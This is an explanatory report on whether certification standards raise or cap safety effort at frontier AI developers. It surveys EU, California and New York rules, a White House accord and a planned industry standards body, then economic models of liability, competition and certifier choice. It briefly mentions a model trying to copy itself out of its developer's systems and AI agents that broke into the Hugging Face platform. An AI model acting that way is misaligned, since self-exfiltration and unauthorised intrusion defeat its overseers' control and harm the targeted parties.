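# Do Certification Standards Raise or Cap Safety Effort among Frontier AI Developers?

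## What a frontier AI standard would certify, and why it might backfire

A certification standard is a published set of requirements that an outside assessor uses to check a company or product. Manufacturers, hospitals and food exporters have worked under such standards for decades. Governments, standards organisations and AI companies are now designing them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The standards aim to prevent severe harms, such as an attacker using a model to make a biological weapon, or a developer losing control of its model.

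Critics fear that certification could lead companies to do what the standard requires and no more. Because of certification, a developer that already exceeds the standard might cut back towards it, or one that meets the standard might stop improving when it would otherwise have continued. Either would be a capping effect. Evidence that developers above the standard maintained or increased their safety effort after certification, compared with similar uncertified developers, would refute this claim.

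The other fear is that compliance may give developers a liability shield, meaning any rule that reduces or removes their legal responsibility when their models cause harm. The shield would lower safety only if judges or legislators actually grant it and developers take less care as a result. If courts treat a certificate as one piece of evidence among many, it offers developers little protection. If courts do honour the shield but developers behave as before, victims lose compensation, but the models are no more dangerous.

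Nobody has yet measured either effect among frontier developers. Most of the useful evidence comes from older industries with thousands of firms and products that change slowly. Frontier AI has a handful of firms and a product that changes every few months, so each finding needs a separate judgement about how far it applies.

### Writers, auditors and accreditors

Certification usually splits the work between a body that writes the standard, an auditor that checks companies against it, and an accreditor that checks the auditor. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, follows this pattern. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it, and the two organisations published it in December 2023, but neither certifies anyone. Schellman, a private firm accredited by the American ANSI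 National Accreditation Board, audited Anthropic, which announced its certificate in January 2025. The company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation is partly meant to counter that incentive.

The value of a certificate depends on the kind of standard behind it. A management-system standard prescribes procedures and responsibilities, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO 14001 does for environmental management. A factory certified to ISO 14001 has set environmental objectives and tracks them, but it may still pollute more than an uncertified factory. A performance standard prescribes a measurable result and leaves the method open. For example, a crash test standard can limit the forces measured on a dummy in an impact at a given speed, and the carmaker decides how to meet that limit.

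A management-system standard might require an AI developer to test every new model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers, name an executive who decides on release, and record the decision in writing. A performance standard might require that a team of hired biologists, given a fixed number of hours, fail to get usable weapon instructions from the model. The performance standard is far harder to write because experts would have to agree on the test and then keep replacing it as models improve.

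The two kinds of standard also let developers do the minimum in different ways. Under a performance standard, a developer can stop once it passes, because further work earns no further credit. A management-system standard normally requires continual improvement, but it lets the company choose its own targets, and the company can set them low.

### Measuring effort against the bar

Both fears are about safety effort, meaning the money, staff and compute a developer spends, and the delay and lost revenue it accepts, to reduce harm. Delay counts because holding back a finished model for two months may cost a company more than its whole safety team does. Documents mostly don't count, since even a long policy takes few resources to write. More effort doesn't always mean more safety, because a developer can spend heavily on tests that miss the real danger. No developer publishes accounts that would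 let an outsider add up its safety effort, so anyone studying it has to use proxies.

Even with perfect accounts, asking whether the standard raised effort would be too coarse, because it could raise effort at one developer and lower it at another. Suppose effort had a common scale and the standard required 50. A developer at 20 would have to rise by 30 or go without the certificate. A developer at 80 could stay put, go higher, or drop to 50 and still pass. If the weaker developer rose by 30 and the stronger one fell by 30, the average would not change, and a study that reported only the average would miss both the raising effect and the capping effect. Whether the world would be safer depends on who has the more dangerous model, since a gain at a company two years behind the leaders does little to make up for an equal loss at a leading company.

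A standard can also become too low for the same developer over time. An effort of 50 might suit the models of 2026 but fall well short for those of 2028. If nobody revises the standard, the developer can stay certified with precautions designed for older risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency over detailed prescription on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules. But an outdated standard caps effort only if the developer would have done more without it. That counterfactual is the hardest to observe, because every developer faces the same advance at the same time.

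### What the existing rules require

Among the instruments that matter in December 2026, only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate in the ordinary sense. To earn it, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. It may omit some of the controls listed in an annex if it justifies the omission. Anthropic and Google's cloud business both hold certificates. The company defines the scope of its certificate, so a reader has to check whether it covers the training of new models or only the products that customers buy. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a developer of hiring software can hold the same certificate as a developer of frontier models.

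The EU AI Act goes further by placing safety duties on companies that have used at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the European Commission that its own measures are adequate, and it may face more requests for information than the signatories do. Signing therefore brings a procedural benefit, but one much weaker than protection against a lawsuit.

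Signatories must assess four classes of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They should bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, with adequate staff, computing power and access. That access may include versions of the model with most safeguards removed, and the recommended minimum is twenty business days before release. A developer can skip the outside evaluators when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen.

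The Code comes close to a performance standard on security, where it requires a result but leaves the method open. Each signatory must define a security goal that covers at least defence against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. Insiders include a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. This minimum is fairly modest because it doesn't name foreign intelligence services, although a developer must also plan for other attackers it expects. On the bigger question of how much risk is acceptable before release, each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria.

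California's SB 53 relies almost entirely on such self-written rules. Its stricter tier covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. Kodama and Chen explain that the framework then legally binds the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Staff who work on risk get special whistleblower protection.

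A violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the tier. The more a developer promises in its framework, the more the state can fine it for, which seems to give developers an incentive to write modest frameworks. Publication pushes the other way, because employees, customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and notice a thin one. It is unclear from the statute alone which pressure is stronger.

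New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles the Californian law. Kodama and Chen note that it differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in requiring more detailed frameworks. Illinois has followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mainly require a company to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. They do not set the level of risk the policy must achieve, so compliance does not necessarily show that a model is safe.

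### The White House commitment and the planned self-regulator

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a two-page voluntary agreement. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it reveals. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether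 the controls are working. A committee of independent board directors should receive reports from everyone involved.

The commitment is a small management-system standard with an audit. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, but the company chooses those controls. The commitment creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta, which had declined the European Code, signed this one, plausibly because an unenforced promise constrains it less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish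 standards and best practices. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other governance questions unanswered.

An external auditor needs a standard to audit against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could provide one, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Under this model, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, industry participants write the rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and can expel members, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews the rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions.

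Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised AI self-regulator in April, and records that Google adopted the structure in June and that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, made his own proposal in July. Hassabis wanted an American-led body that would test frontier models before release. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The leading laboratories would pay for it. Fortune (2026) reported that its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, and that the body would design the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the concept as a middle option between free markets and top-down control, and counted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent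 and Senator Dave McCormick among those warming to it.

The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the joint work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight.

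The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its planned tasks include supporting third-party testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, creating a system for qualifying outside auditors, and specifying how the laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. 李 adds that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late September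 they were still discussing candidates for chief executive, some of whom they had not yet approached, and the Authority appears not to have launched by early December.

So under the September plan, the Authority would copy FINRA's form without the statutory authority and government oversight that give FINRA its force. An essay in Lawfare lists these two features, along with mandatory membership, as what separates a supervised self-regulator from a voluntary club. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, has none of the three. The Authority's founders would also shape the standard, qualify the auditors and then face the audits, roles that the ISO system keeps separate.

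### The case for standards

Supporters start with the developers that do the least on safety, which can stay out of a voluntary scheme. The Lawfare essay notes that xAI was the only major frontier laboratory that did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Staying out doesn't prove that a company neglects safety, but it shows why the essay argues for compulsory membership. A binding rule reaches the companies that would never volunteer, which are also the ones with the most room to improve.

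Developers themselves make a second argument, based on competition. If one company spends three months on extra tests while its rival releases a model, it loses customers and perhaps its lead. A shared rule makes both companies wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the laboratories to coordinate on testing and auditing, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that talks between the three companies had begun before then. The argument is serious, but it depends on the rule covering every developer that matters, and the Authority's first round would leave out Meta.

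Standards also give buyers and courts information. A hospital that buys access to a model can't inspect its training, and Trump told reporters after the September meeting that even outside examiners would find it hard to get into systems so complex. He meant this as a reason for self-policing, but it is equally a reason for a trustworthy certificate. Duball points out that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A standard would give a judge something to measure conduct against. It can help plaintiffs as well as defendants. Lawyers suing OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face have invoked California's frontier AI statute to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

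The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says a private body is attractive because it can rewrite its rules faster than a federal agency can. A standard that its owners revise every few months would be much less likely to hold safety effort at an old level, provided that the owners want to raise it.

### The case against

Much of the opposition starts with that proviso. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. 李 describes a related worry within the industry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry and exclude open-source developers from the drafting. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta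 executive, has also criticised it. A year before its friendlier article, the Washington Examiner published an attack on self-regulators as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

These complaints are about who writes the standards, but control over the writing can lead to standards that cap effort. Companies that write their own standard have a strong incentive to require only what they already do. They then pass without doing more, newcomers have to spend money to catch up, and safety effort at the frontier doesn't change. The open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, which concerns corporate climate standards, describes such standards as setting minimum expectations and warns of undue influence by vested interests. Climate standards involve far more participants than AI standards would. Three AI companies drafting rules for a dozen or so could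 steer the result more easily, though they would probably also find it harder to hide that they had done so.

Another objection is that a new body may take the place of action. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about risk by founding an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. On that view, a low standard is less of a danger than the drop in concern that follows the announcement.

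Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would rather change the companies' incentives directly, through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" (quoted in Duball). If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to guard even against dangers that a standard had not anticipated. A certification scheme could coexist with that remedy if it left liability intact, but one that gave certified developers legal protection, as safe-harbour bills would, might weaken it. How much would depend on whether the standard demanded at least as much care as the threat of a lawsuit had.

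## Economic theory: when a standard raises effort and when it caps it

Economists model a firm as spending money on precautions to reduce what it expects to pay for the harm it causes. The firm stops when another dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar. A standard can change effort only by changing that calculation, so its effect depends largely on what the firm gains by complying and what it still owes for harm afterwards.

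### Two firms and one standard

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on safety effort for a new model, and the expected harm to everyone else is then 400/(1 + x) million dollars. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of a $4 billion disaster counts as $400 million. The first $9 million of spending cuts expected harm from $400 million to $40 million, while the next $10 million only cuts it to $20 million. The numbers are invented, but diminishing returns of this kind are a normal assumption.

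If the firm has to pay a share s of the harm, it chooses x to minimise

x + s × 400/(1 + x).

Spending one more million on effort reduces the firm's expected payments by s × 400/(1 + x)² million. The firm keeps spending until that saving falls to one million, at x = 20√s − 1.

A rich firm that would pay for all the harm has s = 1, so it spends 19. That leaves expected harm of 20 and a total cost of 39. Spending 19 is also best for society, because the firm counts all of other people's losses as its own. A poor firm that would go bankrupt after paying a quarter of the damages has s = 1/4, so it spends 9. That leaves expected harm of 40, of which the firm expects to pay 10, so its total cost is only 19. The poor firm is less careful only because its victims would bear the rest of the loss.

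A voluntary standard that requires an effort of 14, with a certificate that has no legal effect, would not change either firm's effort. The rich firm already exceeds it. The poor firm would spend 14 and still expect to pay a quarter of the remaining 26.7, for a total of 20.7, so it prefers to stay at 9, for a total of 19. If the certificate brought in more than $1.7 million of extra profit, the poor firm would raise its effort to 14. The rich firm would collect the same reward without changing its effort, so a commercial reward of this kind can raise effort among low-effort firms without lowering it among high-effort ones.

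Under a full liability shield, by contrast, a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for harm, so its total cost is 14 and further effort saves it nothing. Both firms therefore choose an effort of 14. The standard raises effort at the poor firm, where expected harm falls from 40 to 26.7, but caps it at the rich firm, where expected harm rises from 20 to 26.7.

Average effort is 14 both before and after, yet combined harm falls from 60 to 53.3 because the extra spending comes from the firm that had done less. This result depends on the two models being equally dangerous. Suppose the rich firm's model is more capable, with expected harm of 900/(1 + x). Left alone, the firm would spend 29, leaving harm of 30, but under the shield it spends 14, leaving harm of 60. Combined harm rises from 70 to 86.7.

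### The level of the bar and the strength of the shield

With both models back at 400, changing the standard or the shield gives very different results.

| Rule | Rich firm's effort | Poor firm's effort | Combined expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 19 | 9 | 60.0 |
| Voluntary standard of 5, full shield | 5 | 5 | 133.3 |
| Voluntary standard of 14, full shield | 14 | 14 | 53.3 |
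| Voluntary standard of 18, full shield | 18 | 18 | 42.1 |
| Voluntary standard of 30, full shield | 30 | 9 | 52.9 |
| Voluntary standard of 14, chance of liability cut by 30% | 15.7 | 14 | 50.6 |
| Voluntary standard of 14, damages cut by 30% | 15.7 | 9 | 63.9 |
| Compulsory standard of 14, no shield | 19 | 14 | 46.7 |

With a full liability shield, each firm complies as long as the standard costs less than its present total, which is 39 for the rich firm and 19 for the poor one. A standard that costs 5 leads both firms to spend less on precautions. If it costs 30, only the rich firm complies, and it spends more than society would want in order to escape its liability. A standard that costs just under 19 gives the best results, but setting it there would require knowing both firms' finances and how well their precautions work.

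A partial liability shield can do better than a full one. If compliance cuts the chance that a court holds the firm liable by 30 percent, the poor firm gains just enough to comply, and the rich firm's effort drops only to 15.7 because it still expects to pay for most of the harm. Once the cut reaches about 44 percent, the rich firm's effort falls to 14. A company with a valuable reputation may stay above the bar even with a full legal shield, because the shield doesn't protect it from losing customers after a disaster.

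The form of the shield also matters. Cutting damages by 30 percent doesn't help the poor firm, which could pay only a quarter of them anyway. It reduces what the rich firm would pay and leaves the public with more risk than before. A shield is attractive to a company with limited assets only if it reduces the chance of having to pay at all or removes most of the damages.

Limited assets matter even for companies as large as the frontier developers, because a catastrophe that killed millions of people would bankrupt any of them. The same developer can therefore act like the rich firm when the risk is a data leak and like the poor firm when it is a pandemic. A liability shield would weaken its incentives most for ordinary harms, which it could afford to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit is already weak for catastrophes, so a good standard has more room to raise effort there.

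### Regulation and liability together

The example simplifies the model in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which became a standard reference when it appeared as an article the next year. Shavell's firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only the average, so it has to set one standard that is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability adjusts to each firm's risk, but the firm may be unable to pay, and victims may never sue because they can't trace the harm or because each has lost too little. If a terrorist used an AI model to help design a pathogen, for example, investigators might never learn which model it was.

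When firms face both a compulsory standard and liability, each takes the level of care the standard requires or the level the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. Shavell modeled this for firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard drops to $70. That standard raises care only at firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and the rest exceed it because they fear being sued. If firms have assets of $60,000 and victims sue 50 percent of the time, the best standard is $86.12 again, and no firm exceeds it because liability is too weak. A minimum standard can therefore become the most that any firm does, even if complying with it doesn't protect firms from lawsuits.

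In Shavell's model, firms pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence law, a firm pays only if a court finds that it took less than reasonable care, and the firm may have to guess how much care the court will require. Consider three cases in which the court's requirement averages 19. If the rich firm knows that the court will require exactly 19, it spends 19 and owes nothing. If the court is equally likely to require 18 or 20, the firm spends 20, because a little extra effort removes all the risk of liability. But if the court is equally likely to require 4 or 34, the firm would have to spend 34 to remove that risk. It does better to spend about 13 and accept an even chance of having to pay for any harm, for a total expected cost of 27.3.

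*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), a working paper that led to a 1990 article in the American Economic Review, shows that slight uncertainty about the legal standard makes firms too careful, while great uncertainty makes them too careless. Its example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology whose dangers courts had little experience judging. Courts now have similarly little experience with frontier AI.

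Kolstad and colleagues then added a compulsory minimum, assuming that no court would accept less care than the minimum but that a court might well require more. The firm can rule out the most lenient outcomes, so it expects a stricter court and takes more care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. Like Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit leads firms to take the additional care.

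That advice becomes dangerous if a legislature adopts the low minimum and then fully shields compliant firms from liability. In the example, this results in the standard of 5 and combined harm of 133.3. Both papers assume that a compliant firm can still lose in court, which they describe as the prevailing law of the 1980s.

Unlike a compulsory minimum, which rules out lenient court outcomes, a full shield rules out strict ones. A certificate that gave full protection at 14 would cut effort from 20 to 14 at the firm that expected the court to require 18 or 20, but raise it from 13 to 14 at the firm that expected 4 or 34. When the law is very unclear, the fear of lawsuits may produce so little effort that even full protection doesn't reduce it. Supporters of legal protection for AI developers could fairly use this argument if the standard requires more than developers would do under the present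 uncertainty.

### How rivals respond

The analysis so far leaves out competition between firms. But a standard that improves one firm's product also changes what its competitors can gain from theirs.

In the classic argument for minimum standards, buyers can't judge quality, so they pay careful and careless sellers the same price, and the careful ones cut back or leave. Leland showed in 1979 that this deterioration is a general problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard can help in some of them. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed the problem but found that licensing isn't always desirable under other assumptions about suppliers' costs. Leland also found that an industry that writes its own standard will probably set it too high. An AI standard could be too high for start-ups in this sense without requiring the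 leading developers to do anything new.

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) offers the most hopeful result for developers already above the standard. In its model, firms choose their quality and then compete on price. A standard that forces the weaker firm to improve makes the two products more alike, which threatens a price war. The better firm then improves its own product to restore some of the difference, even though it already met the standard. Quality-adjusted prices still fall, and every customer gets better quality.

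The result depends on the model's assumptions. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) adds customers who prefer one brand for reasons other than quality, and the better firm then responds to a standard by cutting its quality. Its best choice of quality is (3t − θ)/(9t − 1), where θ is the weaker firm's quality and t measures brand attachment. With t = 1, the better firm lowers its quality by an eighth of a point for each point the weaker firm gains. A stronger rival takes some of its customers and pushes down its price, so investing in quality earns less. *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard* (Farzin and Akao, 2013) also finds that an intermediate standard leads the more efficient firm to reduce its quality. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000), firms compete on quantity instead of price,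 and a mild standard reduces total welfare.

Garella also found that a standard can change firms' behaviour even when both already exceed it. If customers are unsure of a new entrant's quality, the standard rules out the worst possibilities. The entrant then looks better to them, and the established firm responds by lowering its quality. Even an easy AI standard might therefore reduce an established developer's safety effort.

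These models apply to frontier AI only where customers pay for safety. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to a bioweapon maker, since the benefit goes to other people. Customers must also be able to see which developers exceed the standard. Suppose buyers used to pay more for a developer scoring 19 than for one scoring 14, the pass mark, but now check only whether a developer is certified. The developer scoring 19 loses its reward for the last five points and has a reason to stop at the pass mark, even if its liability is unchanged. Publishing the scores would avoid this problem.

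*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The businesses suffer when the chatbot gives bad advice, and the provider may underinvest in safety because it captures only part of the benefit to its customers. A compulsory minimum raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy reports that Laufer and colleagues found, in a simpler model, that weak regulation can lower investment, but that this result disappears once the model includes competition and bargaining over fees. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for certifying frontier developers.

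A leading company can also influence a standard before anyone adopts it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that a minimum standard normally raises quality at both firms. But if the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard, the regulator chooses a weaker one and welfare falls. Frontier AI developers published their safety policies before most of the laws on frontier AI safety existed.

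### Work that the standard leaves out

Safety effort is a single number in the example, but a real developer divides it among many tasks, and auditors can check only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why this matters with the case of teachers paid according to their students' test scores, who may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

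Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that measured and unmeasured work draw on the same limited attention. The best reward for the measured task then depends on how much unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an hour of audited testing is worth $500 to the public, an hour of open-ended research into unknown dangers is worth $800, and each additional hour of testing takes half an hour away from research. The net gain from that hour of testing is $100, so rewarding it as if it were worth $500 will produce too much testing. If each hour of testing displaced a full hour of research, the public would lose $300. In the extreme case where the unmeasured work is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no performance reward.

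The result depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without a reward, as many safety researchers would. It reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. Software built for an audited hacking test may also help researchers find dangers nobody had thought to test for, and then rewarding the test increases both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest assigning measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could give exploratory research its own staff and budget, which the team preparing for the audit could not borrow.

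Speed is the most important part of safety effort that current audits leave out. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories racing through the period when AI begins to automate AI research. At full speed, the race lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Gan took both figures from a published scenario to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't estimates. If every laboratory had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. If they coordinated on a slower pace, the race would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. Gan argues that the audits in the White House commitment may reduce risk by increasing safety work but won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from being first.

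### Choosing the certifier

A company that can choose its certifier can also choose how strict the examination will be. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) describe a trade-off in which a tough certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers. Companies with attractive products need less help persuading buyers, so they choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. If this applied to AI, the developers with the most sought-after models would have the easiest examiners. In a related model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, sellers apply to a demanding certifier first and try a less demanding one after a rejection. Buyers who never hear of the rejections will overrate the certificate that follows.

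Buyers limit certifiers' leniency in these models by discounting easy certificates. A legal shield removes that limit if the law treats every approved certificate alike. Suppose one certifier requires 14, another requires 10, and both certificates give full protection. Both firms in the example choose 10, and combined harm rises to 72.7, compared with 60 under liability alone. Governments can prevent this by controlling who may certify, but then the outcome depends on how well they supervise the certifiers.

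### A fixed bar under growing risk

Suppose new capabilities later quadruple the danger, so that each firm's expected harm is 1,600/(1 + x). Under liability alone, the rich firm would raise its effort from 19 to 39 and the poor firm from 9 to 19. If the standard remains at 14 and meeting it still gives full protection from liability, both firms stay at 14. Their combined expected harm is then 213.3, compared with 120 under liability alone.

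The standard used to raise the poor firm's effort from 9 to 14, but now it keeps that effort from rising to 19. Its effect reversed when the danger passed 900, a little more than double the original level, even though the standard itself hadn't changed. A compulsory minimum without a shield does much better as the danger grows. At 1,600 both firms exceed it, so it no longer raises their effort, but it doesn't limit it either.

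The requirement would have had to rise from 14 to 29 to keep the same relation to the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which also warns that standards lag behind AI, proposes an independent body to oversee audit quality and public reports at least every quarter. A legislature could also discourage delay by letting developers' legal protection expire unless someone renews the standard.

Frequent revision can discourage improvement if the revisers copy the best current practice. A developer that improves will soon face a stricter requirement, so it may delay the improvement or keep quiet about it. A developer that can meet the stricter requirement more cheaply than its rivals has the opposite incentive and may lobby for that requirement.

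### Telling the two effects apart

Finding that certified developers spend more on safety than uncertified ones would be little evidence that the standard raised spending. With the certificate at 14 and no shield, the rich firm gets certified without changing anything and the poor firm remains uncertified. The certified firm spends $10 million more, but this is entirely a selection effect, because the gap existed before certification.

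A cluster of developers just above the bar is also ambiguous, because they could have risen or fallen to that level. Distinguishing the two requires data that follow each developer over time. If the standard raises effort, developers below the bar would increase their effort before the audit and maintain it afterwards, while those above it would hold steady or, as in Ronnen's model, also improve. If the standard caps effort, developers above the bar would cut back. Certified developers could also keep their effort level as the danger grows, while similar developers without the certificate continue to increase theirs.

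The timing of a decline in safety effort helps to identify its cause. If legal protection is responsible, effort should fall when the protection takes effect, and mainly for the harms it covers. A decline that follows certification without any legal protection would suggest that customers check only whether a developer has passed. Growth in audited testing alongside a decline in other safety research would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's account. When a standard becomes stricter, developers that had stopped at the old level should move up to the new one and stop there.

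Because there are few frontier developers, researchers would need detailed records from each to test these predictions: testing hours per model, safety staff as a share of all staff, weeks between the end of training and release, and releases delayed or cancelled. They would need to start collecting these records before any developer receives a certificate that carries legal protection, because nobody could reconstruct the developers' earlier behavior afterwards.

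## Comparisons of certified and uncertified firms

Older industries already have the kind of records needed for such a test. Governments count factory injuries and require chemical plants to report what they release, and thousands of these factories and plants are certified. Researchers have used the records to compare certified and uncertified firms, mostly under management-system standards, the family that includes ISO/IEC 42001.

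The main difficulty in comparing certified and uncertified firms is selection. A factory with few injuries has little to fix before the auditor arrives, so it can get certified more easily. The bias can also run the other way, because a firm in a dangerous trade may most need a certificate to reassure customers and inspectors. An effective standard could then appear to have no effect, or even to increase injuries.

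Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found an extreme case of this in Spain. Their survey data covered 5,147 companies, 1,898 of which were certified to OHSAS 18001, then the main international standard for managing workplace safety. The certified companies had 0.586 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, almost thirteen times the rate at uncertified ones. Certification is not a plausible cause of this gap, since it was more common in sectors with more accidents. Minor and serious accidents were less frequent at the certified companies, but chance could explain both differences. These are raw rates based on interviews with managers, so they can't show how certification affected any given company.

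### Making the comparison fair

One remedy is matching, which pairs each certified firm with uncertified firms that resemble it in industry, size and past record. When there are too many traits to match one by one, researchers use propensity score matching, which estimates each firm's probability of certifying from those traits and pairs firms with similar probabilities. Matching can only balance recorded traits, and government files rarely show how much a factory's manager cares about safety.

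A "difference-in-differences" study compares how certified and uncertified firms change over time, which removes the effect of any differences between them that stay constant. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 a year at certified factories and from 10 to 9 at similar uncertified ones. The estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year, because the uncertified factories improved by one without it. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. If a new safety director cuts injuries and also applies for the certificate, the estimate wrongly includes the effect of the director's work.

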